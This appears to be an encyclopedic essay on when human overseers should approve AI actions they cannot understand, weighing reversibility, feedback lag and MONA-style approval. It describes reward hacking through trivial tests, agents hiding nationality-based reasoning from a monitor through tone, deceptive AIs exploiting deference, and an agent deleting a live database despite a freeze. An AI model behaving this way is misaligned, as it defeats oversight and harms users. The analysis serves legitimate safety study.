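# Limiting benefit of the doubt for AI actions by reversibility and feedback speed

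## Judging an AI action when nobody can see the reason for it

People who supervise an AI system mostly approve or reject its proposals based on whether they make sense. This works as long as the supervisors understand the matter at least as well as the system does. A system that is more capable than its supervisors in some field will sometimes propose actions whose merits they cannot see, so they cannot use this test. One proposed answer is to allow such an action only if somebody can soon find out whether it was good and can undo it if it was not.

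The *overseer* is the person or institution that decides whether an AI's action may go ahead. An *unexplained action* is one for which the overseer can find no good reason, even after considering any explanation the AI gives. The overseer gives an unexplained action the *benefit of the doubt*, or *defers* to it, by letting it go ahead on the assumption that the AI has a good reason.

### The particle accelerator and Move 37

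In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse it for lack of understanding, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Christiano was discussing training, where developers must choose between rewarding a system for good results and rewarding it for proposals that people can recognise as good. He had serious safety concerns about rewarding results alone. The same choice comes up whenever a finished system asks for permission to act, and he expected it to come up early, because an AI can far exceed human understanding of one subject while still being worse than people at many others.

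It seems likely that people will not understand the reasons for some AI actions, however long the AI spends explaining them. Christiano hoped debate would help. In a debate, a second AI attacks the proposal, the first AI answers, and a human judges the exchange. He did not claim to know that this would work across a wide gap in knowledge. He gave the example of an intelligent judge who knows no calculus and has to decide between two quantum physicists arguing about an accelerator experiment. If the judge is weak enough, he thought, the honest side has no particular advantage.

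The best-known example of a good action that experts could not explain comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against the champion Lee Sedol. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. An overseer who blocked moves that looked like mistakes would have blocked a move that helped win the game.

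It is less clear how far the example applies beyond Go. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, agree that no human overseer could have predicted how strong the move was, but they point out that Go has a perfectly specified goal. AlphaGo was meant to win, and the final score showed whether it had. Where the measure of success may be faulty, a strategy nobody understands could be a good one that people never discovered or a bad one that the measure scores too highly. *MONA* warns against assuming that people can tell which it is, or even notice that the question has come up. AlphaGo also lost the fourth game, after Lee played a move that was, by the same estimate, just as improbable as Move 37.

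### Why failing to see a reason proves little

The commentators reasoned, roughly, that because they saw no good reason for the move, there was none. Philosophers of religion call this a "noseeum" inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the word to Stephen Wykstra, who named it after an insect that is too small to see but can still leave a welt. The inference comes up in the debate over whether suffering counts against the existence of God. When a fawn burns to death in a forest fire, for example, people search for a purpose that would justify God in allowing it, find none, and conclude that none exists. Sceptical theists reject the last step, arguing that a mind so far above ours could easily have reasons we would miss.

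Wykstra proposed a general test, which he named CORNEA (Condition On ReasoNable Epistemic Access). In its simple form, a person may draw a conclusion from what they observe only if it is reasonable to believe that they would probably have observed something different had the conclusion been false. A doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and declares it free of bacteria fails the test, because a contaminated needle would look the same. The sceptical theists' favourite comparison is with an infant, who cannot assess its parents' plans. Failing to see a reason is weaker evidence that none exists when the gap in ability is wider.

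Probabilities show how much less. Suppose that 5% of the actions an AI proposes in some field are bad. If an action is bad, there is a 95% chance that the overseer will see no good reason for it. If it is good, there is still an 80% chance that the overseer will see none, because the field is largely beyond the overseer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an unexplained action is bad:

P(bad | no reason seen) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.0475 / 0.8075 ≈ 5.9%

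An overseer who looks for a reason and finds none has learned almost nothing, because the probability that the action is bad has risen only from 5% to 5.9%. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 would be bad, and 475 of those would be unexplained. Of the 9,500 good proposals, 7,600 would also be unexplained. An overseer who refused every unexplained action would block sixteen good actions for each bad one, and would still let through the 25 bad actions that seemed to have a good reason.

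The result depends heavily on the 80% chance that the overseer fails to see the reason for a good action. The table varies this chance and keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Chance of seeing no reason for a good action | Probability that an unexplained action is bad |
|---|---|
| 10% (overseer and AI are near equals) | 33% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 5.9% |
| 95% (overseer is lost in the field) | 5.0% |

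Between near equals, then, failing to see a reason is a serious warning, but in the bottom row it carries no information. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine (2012) defend CORNEA using conditional probabilities like these. On the probabilistic version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, "I see no reason" can support "there is no reason" only if the chance of seeing none when there is one is below one half, and only the top row meets that condition.

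Repeated unexplained actions probably add less evidence against a system than multiplying their individual effects would suggest. In the worked example, a bad action is about 1.19 times as likely as a good one to be unexplained. If ten unexplained actions in a row were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise an overseer's suspicion that the system was bad throughout from 5% to about 23%, but they probably aren't independent. Perrine and Wykstra object to a similar calculation in the religious case. They argue that the early examples count against the idea of a God who always explains himself, and that once that idea is rejected, later examples are to be expected. Similarly, an overseer who has already learned that they can't understand a system's chemistry learns little from an eleventh proposal they can't follow.

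### The opening for a deceptive system

This arithmetic does not show that the action is probably good. The 5.9% is reassuring almost entirely because the overseer started with 5%, and that starting figure has to come from outside the calculation.

A chess novice who cannot see the point of a grandmaster's move can still assume it has one, because the novice knows the grandmaster is trying to win. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly says that an ordinary player who sees a strong chess program make an unexpected move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. But the entry defines this kind of competence by the agent's own preferences. An AI's great ability makes it more likely that a strange action serves the AI's goals, but doesn't show whether those are the goals the overseer wanted it to have.

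An AI's past good behaviour does not settle whether to trust an action nobody can explain. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares sceptical theism with the "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's name for the possibility that an AI with harmful goals behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Sceptical theists argue that an evil that looks pointless may serve a purpose people cannot see, and Danaher reads Bostrom as arguing that an AI's apparent benevolence may likewise be misleading. Both arguments rely on a mind that can plan further ahead than people can follow. An overseer who accepts that the system may have good reasons beyond human understanding must therefore also accept that it may have equally hidden reasons to deceive. Critics of sceptical theism make the same point about God, arguing that a believer who cannot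 rule out hidden justifications for suffering cannot easily rule out hidden justifications for deception either.

A deceptive system's harmful actions and its brilliant ones look alike to the overseer. If the overseer had initially thought the action was as likely to be bad as not, the other figures in the example would put the probability that it was bad at 54% after a failed search for a reason. A deceptive system can also attach plausible explanations to its harmful proposals. If the overseer then fails to see a good reason for only 60% of the harmful proposals, the probability in the original example that an unexplained action is bad falls from 5.9% to 3.8%, because more of the bad actions seem to make sense. Below, *exploitation* means a deceptive AI's use of the overseer's deference to get harmful actions accepted.

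Always deferring to the AI would not work, because an overseer who always assumed a hidden good reason would have no grounds for stopping anything. Critics make a similar objection to sceptical theists, who they say should, by their own reasoning, never prevent an apparently pointless evil, since for all they know it serves some greater good.

### The rule and its two conditions

Since the overseer cannot judge the reason for an unexplained action, the proposed rule is to defer only if someone can check the action's outcome soon and can undo its effects. These two conditions are meant to limit the harm from a mistake. Whether a 5.9% risk is worth taking depends on the stakes, as does the break-even probability, at which deferring and refusing have equal expected value.

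The condition about checking concerns the *feedback lag*, the time between an action and the first reliable evidence of whether it was good. The condition about undoing requires the action to be *reversible*, meaning that someone has the authority and means to restore the prior state with little loss or effort compared with what is at stake. An effect is only *compensable* if nobody can erase it but somebody can make up for it, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge.

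The full rule is a proposal that combines ideas from different sources. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, comes closest to stating it. The paper limits how far developers may automate an action based on five properties: the severity of the harm if the action is wrong, reversibility, time pressure, verifiability, and exposure to an adversary. Reversibility ranks highest because it "converts an error into a cost", and verifiability requires a check that is independent of the model that acts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also treats verifiability and reversibility as separate properties of a task, and says that hard-to-verify work requires a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Both papers discuss delegation in general, so applying these two properties to actions that the overseer cannot explain goes a step further than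 either paper.

Four cases show that an action can meet one condition without meeting the other.

Suppose an AI proposes a memory limit for a web server that no engineer on the team would have chosen. The overseer may defer to the AI, because the team can tell from error rates and loading times within an hour whether the new limit helps, and an engineer can restore the old one in a minute. This holds for a setting whose effects stay on the server. An engineer could just as easily reverse a change that gave outsiders access to the server, but could not take back any data they had copied in the meantime.

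Suppose a company's AI drafts an oddly worded public statement to customers, and nobody can see why it chose those words. The reaction will come within hours, but deleting the statement will not make people forget it, and the company may be bound by any promise it made. *Metis AI* (2026) uses the term "consequential irreversibility" for digital actions whose legal, financial or reputational effects spread through human institutions and cannot be reversed. The company may be able to compensate the people affected, but that would not undo the effects, so under the rule the overseer refuses to approve the statement.

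An AI advises a laboratory to drop its main line of work and spend five years on an approach that its scientists think is hopeless. The plan is partly reversible, because the director can change course in any year but can't recover the money and time already spent. Reliable evidence about the approach may not arrive until near the end of the five years. Under the rule, the overseer refuses the full strategy but could accept a pilot of a few weeks if its result would help show whether the approach works.

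An AI proposes to erase an archive of old measurements that it rates as worthless. If it is wrong, nobody will find out until somebody needs the measurements, perhaps a decade later, when they can't be restored. The overseer refuses because the action fails on both reversibility and feedback speed.

The archive also shows how the two conditions interact. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, contains twelve pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the action is reversible. In one pair, the agent either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Moving the archive to the Trash instead of deleting it would not help if the system empties the Trash after thirty days and nobody misses the measurements for ten years. The period in which someone can undo an action is useful only if it is longer than the feedback lag.

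Christiano's accelerator falls into the same category as the research strategy. Builders would need years to find out whether the design was good and could not recover what they had spent, so under the rule the overseer rejects it unless a quick, cheap trial can stand in for the finished machine. A rule's *forgone capability* is the value of the good actions it blocks because nobody could confirm that they were good, and this would include the value of a brilliant accelerator.

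A stricter alternative to this rule would have the overseer refuse every action they do not understand, an idea that Farquhar and colleagues build into training. A looser one would have the overseer defer more widely, based on the system's competence and track record, even when the evidence comes late or the effects are permanent.

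## The case for deferring only when errors can be seen soon and undone

An overseer who cannot tell whether an unexplained action is good can still estimate how much harm it would do if it were a mistake. If the harm would be small, the overseer can defer despite serious doubts about the AI, but even a slight doubt is a reason to refuse if the harm would be ruinous. The case for deferring only when errors can be seen soon and undone is that people can keep the harm from such errors small.

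### How much doubt an overseer can accept

Suppose an unexplained action brings a gain G if it is good and a loss L if it is bad, and refusing it brings neither. If the probability that the action is bad is p, the expected value of deferring is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The expected value of deferring is zero, the same as refusing, when the probability p that the action is bad equals G / (G + L). On average, the overseer does better by deferring when p is below this break-even probability and by refusing when p is above it.

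If somebody can undo the action, the loss has two parts. A bad action does damage until someone discovers the mistake, and then the undoing itself costs something:

L = damage per day × feedback lag in days + cost of undoing

In a hypothetical warehouse, an AI proposes a delivery schedule that no manager would have chosen. A good schedule would gain the firm 10 (in thousands of pounds). A bad one would cost 1 a day in late deliveries for the two days before the managers noticed, plus 3 to return to the old schedule. The loss is then 1 × 2 + 3 = 5, and the break-even probability of error is 10 / 15, or 67%. Suppose the AI instead proposes to destroy the warehouse's only copies of its old contracts. This would save 10 in storage but lose 1,000 if the firm turned out to need them, so the break-even probability falls to 10 / 1,010, or about 1%.

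An overseer with the 5.9% suspicion from the earlier example should therefore accept the schedule and keep the contracts. On average, accepting the schedule gains about 9.1, while destroying the contracts loses about 49. At that level of suspicion, there are sixteen good actions for each bad one, so deferring is worthwhile on average as long as the loss is less than sixteen times the gain.

The schedule would be worth trying even if the overseer had initially thought the action was as likely to be bad as good. After a failed search for a reason, the overseer would put the probability that it was bad at 54%, still below the 67% threshold. The rule's main attraction is probably that people who disagree widely about how likely an AI is to be deceptive can often agree on what to do when a mistake would do little harm and could be corrected.

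A long feedback lag can make a reversible action as dangerous as an irreversible one. The table varies only one of the schedule's figures, how long the managers take to notice a mistake.

| Feedback lag | Loss if the schedule is bad | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5 | 67% |
| 30 days | 33 | 23% |
| 157 days | 160 | 5.9% |
| 5 years | 1,828 | 0.5% |

With a suspicion of 5.9%, the overseer could accept a lag of up to about five months. With a lag of five years, a bad schedule would do more damage than destroying the contracts, although the managers could still bring back the old schedule for 3. The figures also depend on the damage staying at 1 a day. If it doubled every day, as it might when one error causes others, the damage over ten days would total 1,023 instead of 10.

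The rule requires that errors can be undone as well as seen soon, because noticing an error quickly does not help if nobody can act on it. If the warehouse had promised its customers that it would keep the new schedule for 1,000 days, the managers would learn on the second day that the schedule was bad and would still lose 1,000.

The calculation is reliable only if its estimates are accurate. It assumes that the check will reveal a bad action after the lag and that the overseer knows the possible loss beforehand. It also uses the same p for low-stakes and high-stakes actions, which would be wrong for an AI that behaved well only when the stakes were low.

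### Learning from mistakes when each one is small

The break-even formula covers a single decision, but an AI that runs a warehouse makes thousands, and its developers can retrain it when they see it going wrong. In 2021 Christiano described a "low stakes" setting in which such retraining would keep the total loss small. He was defining a research problem in training AI systems, not proposing a rule for approving actions, but his analysis gives a precise reason to want quick feedback and small losses together.

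In his sense, a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out situations where the AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. If an AI in a low-stakes situation began to try, its developers would have time to collect data and change its behaviour before anything irreversible happened.

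In the formal definition, T is the number of decisions, and ρ (rho) limits how much utility one decision can lose. It is the largest possible difference in expected utility between two outputs, if the AI behaves as people would want from then on. The *latency*, k, measures how quickly developers can learn from experience. Before the AI makes a decision, they can train it on everything up to the decision k steps earlier. The goal is for the AI's total utility to come within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model, one that does what people want, would achieve. The O notation omits a constant factor.

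Suppose the constant is 1, the most one decision can lose is 1, k is 2 and the AI makes 10,000 decisions. The shortfall is then at most 1 × 2 × √10,000 = 200, which is 2% of the worst possible loss of 10,000. Over a million decisions the limit rises to 2,000, or 0.2% of the worst possible loss. The average loss per decision shrinks because the AI keeps learning from its mistakes.

Christiano points out that this limit is useful only if ρk, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose the whole operation is worth 10,000. If a single decision could lose 1,000, the limit would be 200,000, far more than the operation is worth. If a decision could lose only 1 but the developers needed another 100 decisions before they could learn from it, the limit would be 10,000, the operation's entire value. The rule's two conditions correspond roughly to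 ρ and k, since being able to undo decisions keeps ρ small and finding out soon whether they were good keeps k small.

Christiano argues that retraining would meet the goal, using the simplest case, where k is 1. He starts with a history in which an aligned model makes every decision, then replaces its choices with the AI's own, one at a time from the earliest onwards. Each replacement lowers the expected total by whatever that one choice loses. The last replacement produces the AI's actual history, so the total shortfall is the sum of these losses.

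The developers therefore only have to keep the sum of the separate losses small. They can do this with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts the model a little after each decision towards outputs that score better. Online learning theory, which studies algorithms that learn while they act, shows that the sum grows only in proportion to √T if the loss function is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no smaller dips where training could get stuck) and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed. Nobody has to foresee which decisions will be difficult. When conditions change, the AI may do badly for a while, but each bad decision does little harm and the new data soon corrects the AI.

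The argument assumes that developers can compute the utility of each decision exactly, and Christiano says they can't. The best decision may depend on facts that nobody gets feedback on for years. He therefore settles for a weaker goal, that the AI should do as well as an aligned model in subjective expectation, even if not in every actual case. Such slow feedback is why an overseer would require that errors can be seen early as well as undone.

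He also assumes that the result for convex losses roughly holds for neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex. He argues informally that if gradient descent fails to find the best model, this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why aligned models aren't much harder to find. He said the experiments he knew of broadly fit this view and that he would change his mind if others did not.

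Even if both assumptions hold, the argument covers only part of the danger. Christiano divided the alignment problem roughly into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and started with the low-stakes part because he knew how to define it. He also accepted that small harms nobody understands could add up to a very bad outcome.

### When nobody can repair the mistake

An AI in the low-stakes setting learns by making mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied what an AI can learn when some mistakes can't be repaired. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle.

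In their model, an agent meets one situation after another. Each time, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall score is the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. It never observes the payoffs, since people in real life see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely minus its own.

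Multiplying the payoffs instead of adding them sets a much harder standard. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at every step has an average payoff of 0.999, which looks excellent, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret approaches 1 as T grows for any algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls to zero. In that case, the agent either keeps asking at a substantial rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows beforehand which situations it will meet.

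The proof represents the possible situations as points on a line and cuts the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and the mentor's advice about one section gives no information about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The questions reach at most a tenth of the sections. Everywhere else the agent has to guess, and it guesses wrong at around 450,000 steps. If the steepness of the payoff function is set to 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of getting through all 450,000 wrong guesses safely is about 1 in 77,000.

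The agent can gradually stop asking if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are somewhat random, so that an adversary cannot choose each one exactly.

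They also assume "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these conditions, their algorithm follows its best guess about the mentor's policy in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. As T grows, its regret and rate of asking both approach zero.

These results are a good reason to treat irreversible actions separately, but they support the rule only indirectly. The benchmark is the mentor's performance, so an agent that matches an unsafe mentor is unsafe too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid uses where no such mentor exists. Matching the mentor also doesn't help with actions that are better than anything the mentor would have thought of. If AlphaGo had asked the commentators for a move instead of playing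 Move 37, they would presumably have suggested a different one.

The model also assumes that the agent cooperates. The agent follows an algorithm that asks for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, and it then does what the mentor shows it. A deceptive AI could avoid asking, and the theorem gives no protection against that.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the positive result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, and whose actions can permanently change the situations they meet later. Without help, such an agent faces what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can tell them apart only by trying one. They prove that an agent with a mentor and local generalization can bring both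 its average shortfall and its rate of asking down to zero over time.

It may take an extremely long time. The number of questions in their bound grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out the other factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions when n is 1, about 530,000 when n is 10 and about 930,000 when n is 100. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Among other things, it has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which would require something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. An overseer cannot yet rely on this method to hand over irreversible decisions to an AI.

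### Waiting before an irreversible choice

An overseer can often postpone a decision about an irreversible action instead of approving or refusing it at once. Economists studying nature conservation worked out when postponing is worthwhile. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced an idea now called *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

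The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that people could preserve or turn into farmland. They know what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information. Clearing it can't be undone, but if they wait, they may find out what it is worth and can still clear it later. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever. If they can also wait, the test is stricter, because clearing it now must also be better than waiting and then choosing.

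By the same reasoning, the break-even formula is sometimes too permissive. Suppose an irreversible action would gain 10 if it is good and lose 120 if it is bad, and the overseer's suspicion is again 5.9%. The break-even probability is 7.7%, so deferring is better than refusing permanently, with an expected value of about 2.4. But if the overseer could find out within a month whether the action is good, and approve it only if it is, the expected value would be about 9.4. Waiting is worth about 7 more than acting now, so the overseer should wait unless the month's delay loses more than that.

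Delay loses this value if people cannot resolve their ignorance by waiting, as the OECD chapter notes. Leaving Christiano's particle accelerator unbuilt will not show whether it works, so postponing the decision amounts to refusing unless physicists are likely to understand the argument better in a few years. An overseer who postpones a decision should be able to say what they are waiting to find out.

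Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy. Governments that spend heavily on cutting emissions cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, but the warming that happens while they wait for better science may also be irreversible. Similarly, the rule treats refusal as the safe choice when a doctor cannot see why an AI recommends an unusual drug for a dying patient, but refusing may not be safe for that patient. In the break-even formula, the harm from refusing has to count as part of G, which raises the amount of doubt the doctor should accept.

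There is little evidence on how much difference quasi-option value makes in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but that ordinary questions about what forests are worth mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued another year of learning at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The theory also holds more widely for all-or-nothing choices than for those where the decision-maker can choose how much to commit, as an overseer could by approving part of a plan.

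### Reversibility and checking in recent frameworks for AI agents

In 2025, during a publicised trial of a coding platform, an AI agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. They recovered the data because the platform had kept a snapshot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that reversibility, rather than the instruction to the agent, protected the users. In response, the company that ran the platform separated test data from live data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

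The paper divides actions in software security into five levels of autonomy, from work people do by hand to work a machine does unsupervised. An action qualifies for the highest level only if it can be undone automatically and quickly, a mistake would do little harm, an independent check exists, and an adversary has little opportunity to interfere. Sorting security alerts and removing duplicates meets all four requirements.

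At the level below, the machine acts alone within what the paper calls an "action envelope", a set of permitted actions whose limits an accountable person has fixed in advance. People can veto an action in real time and audit a sample afterwards. The paper is more permissive here than the rule, because when a decision has to be made faster than a person could review it, an action may qualify if it is either easy to undo or easy to check. For example, a machine may block a suspicious source of internet traffic on its own if the block expires automatically. If an action is hard to undo or could do great harm, and there is time for proper review, a person has to approve it.

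The break-even formula suggests that requiring an action to be either easy to undo or easy to check is too loose a rule for actions that nobody can explain. If an action is easy to undo but hard to check, the damage continues until someone happens to notice it. A block that expires automatically avoids this, because it ends whether or not anyone has found a mistake, and the overseer can work out the largest possible loss from its length. If an action is easy to check but hard to undo, a check afterwards can only show what has been lost. A reliable check beforehand makes it less important to be able to undo the action, and some of the paper's checks come before the action, such as the tests that a software patch must pass before release.

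*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also proposes a way to measure whether a check is independent of the AI it is checking. Suppose one AI writes faulty code 10% of the time, and a second AI misses 20% of the faults that someone else planted. If their errors were unrelated, 2% of the first AI's work would be faulty and still get past the second. If the true figure is 6%, the second AI probably shares some of the first one's blind spots. The paper cites experiments in which different AI models made the same programming errors far more often than chance would predict, so shared blind spots are a practical worry for an overseer who uses one AI to check another.

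The framework is untested. The paper reports no new experiment, deals only with software security and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "low" or "high". It says physical systems, where people often cannot undo an action, would need separate treatment.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for information systems in which AI agents act on their own, sets a stricter requirement. Every autonomous act must be reversible in less than five minutes, starting from an "attested" prior state, meaning a verified record of how things stood before. This limits the time needed to undo an act but not the feedback lag. In the warehouse, managers who could restore the old schedule in five minutes would still lose two days of deliveries if they took two days to notice that the new one was bad.

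## The case for refusing every action the overseer does not understand

Under the rule, an overseer who cannot see the reason for an action judges it by its results. A stricter overseer would allow only actions whose merits they can see beforehand, because an AI trained on its results can learn to get results that look good by means its trainers would reject.

The most developed form of this idea is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in January 2025 and presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. MONA is a method for training AI agents, not a rule for which actions a finished system may take. Its experiments are still relevant to such a rule because they show what agents learn when people reward them for results.

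### How an AI learns to look good

In reinforcement learning, developers give an agent a numerical reward for its behaviour and train the agent to earn more reward. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developers would not want if they understood it. It happens because the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings may learn to tell users what they want to hear.

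Flattery takes a single action, but Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes at least two steps to earn high reward from an unwanted strategy. An early step might weaken the evaluation of a later one, or lead to a situation so unfamiliar that people can no longer tell good from bad.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward. This works only if somebody recognises the bad behaviour, finds a correction that does not spoil the agent, and replaces the agent before it does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues thought this approach was reasonable for the systems of 2025 but might fail for more capable ones. The rule based on reversibility and feedback speed has a similar weakness, since it also depends on somebody noticing a bad action in time to reverse it.

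### Approval that comes before the outcome

MONA develops Christiano's 2014 proposal, which appears in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Christiano imagined an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Playing chess, it would choose the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if other moves are better. The agent takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer, so its decisions are no better than the less able of the two could make.

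Christiano still expected such an agent to be useful, because it only has to predict what the overseer would say after hours of thought with help from assistants and powerful computers. He also expected the overseer's mistakes to have mild effects. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would probably get a half-hearted agent, not a hostile one. One of his three main concerns was whether the agent would generally be as useful as one that pursues a goal, though he was cautiously optimistic.

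The ratings have to account for risk. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. Christiano suggested that the overseer could either rate the crossing highly only if the agent knows the bridge is safe, or penalise a disastrous crossing far more heavily than needless caution.

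Christiano allowed the overseer to use hindsight when rating an action, but MONA does not. The overseer may spend months researching a proposed step, or hear the agent's explanation of it, but may not look at what the step led to.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow. In MONA, developers credit an action only with the reward for that step, which makes the training short-sighted, or *myopic*. An agent that learned only this way would be poor at long tasks, so the overseer adds a second reward for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. In a situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

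r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards.

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. The overseer scores thorough tests at 0.9 and very easy ones at 0.8. The program then scores 0.6 against the thorough tests but 1.0 against the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores from both steps, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA compares only the first-step scores, 0.9 and 0.8, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The overseer doesn't need to realise that easy tests are a way to cheat, as long as the overseer rates easy tests slightly lower.

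Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes this difference in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it. To find these incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. With ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Later rewards do not count under MONA, so the agent has an incentive to control only its immediate situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

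The theorem describes what the training rewards, but the finished agent may behave differently. The agent can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer, and a model may have long-term aims that its training never encouraged. A short-sighted agent may also take the first step of a reward hack by accident. The paper illustrates this kind of luck with a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the step that looks best at first happens to lead somewhere good. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one the agent searches for, but the possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules such hacks out.

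### Three experiments

In the main comparisons, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards at each step, but later rewards counted towards earlier actions only for the ordinary agent.

The first experiment resembled the tests example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The team told the agent to write like a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They trained ordinary agents and MONA agents ten times each, with different random seeds. The ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. They earned high rewards but did badly on good tests that the team had kept out of training. The MONA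 agents earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

It is less clear why the MONA agents avoided trivial tests. Interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, so a grader judging only correctness would have no reason to mark it down. Lindner thought that the grading model probably gave slightly higher marks to thorough tests, as a person would, but the team had not tried a grader that looked only at correctness. If he is right, the overseer does not have to recognise a reward hack to prevent it, but does have to disfavour its first step at least slightly.

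The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The same model summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

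In five runs, the ordinary agents scored well above 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. They had learned to describe similar finances in a warmer or cooler tone depending on the applicant's nationality. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect their scores.

The penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one version of the experiment, the team accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still kept them out of its summaries. The team suspects that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

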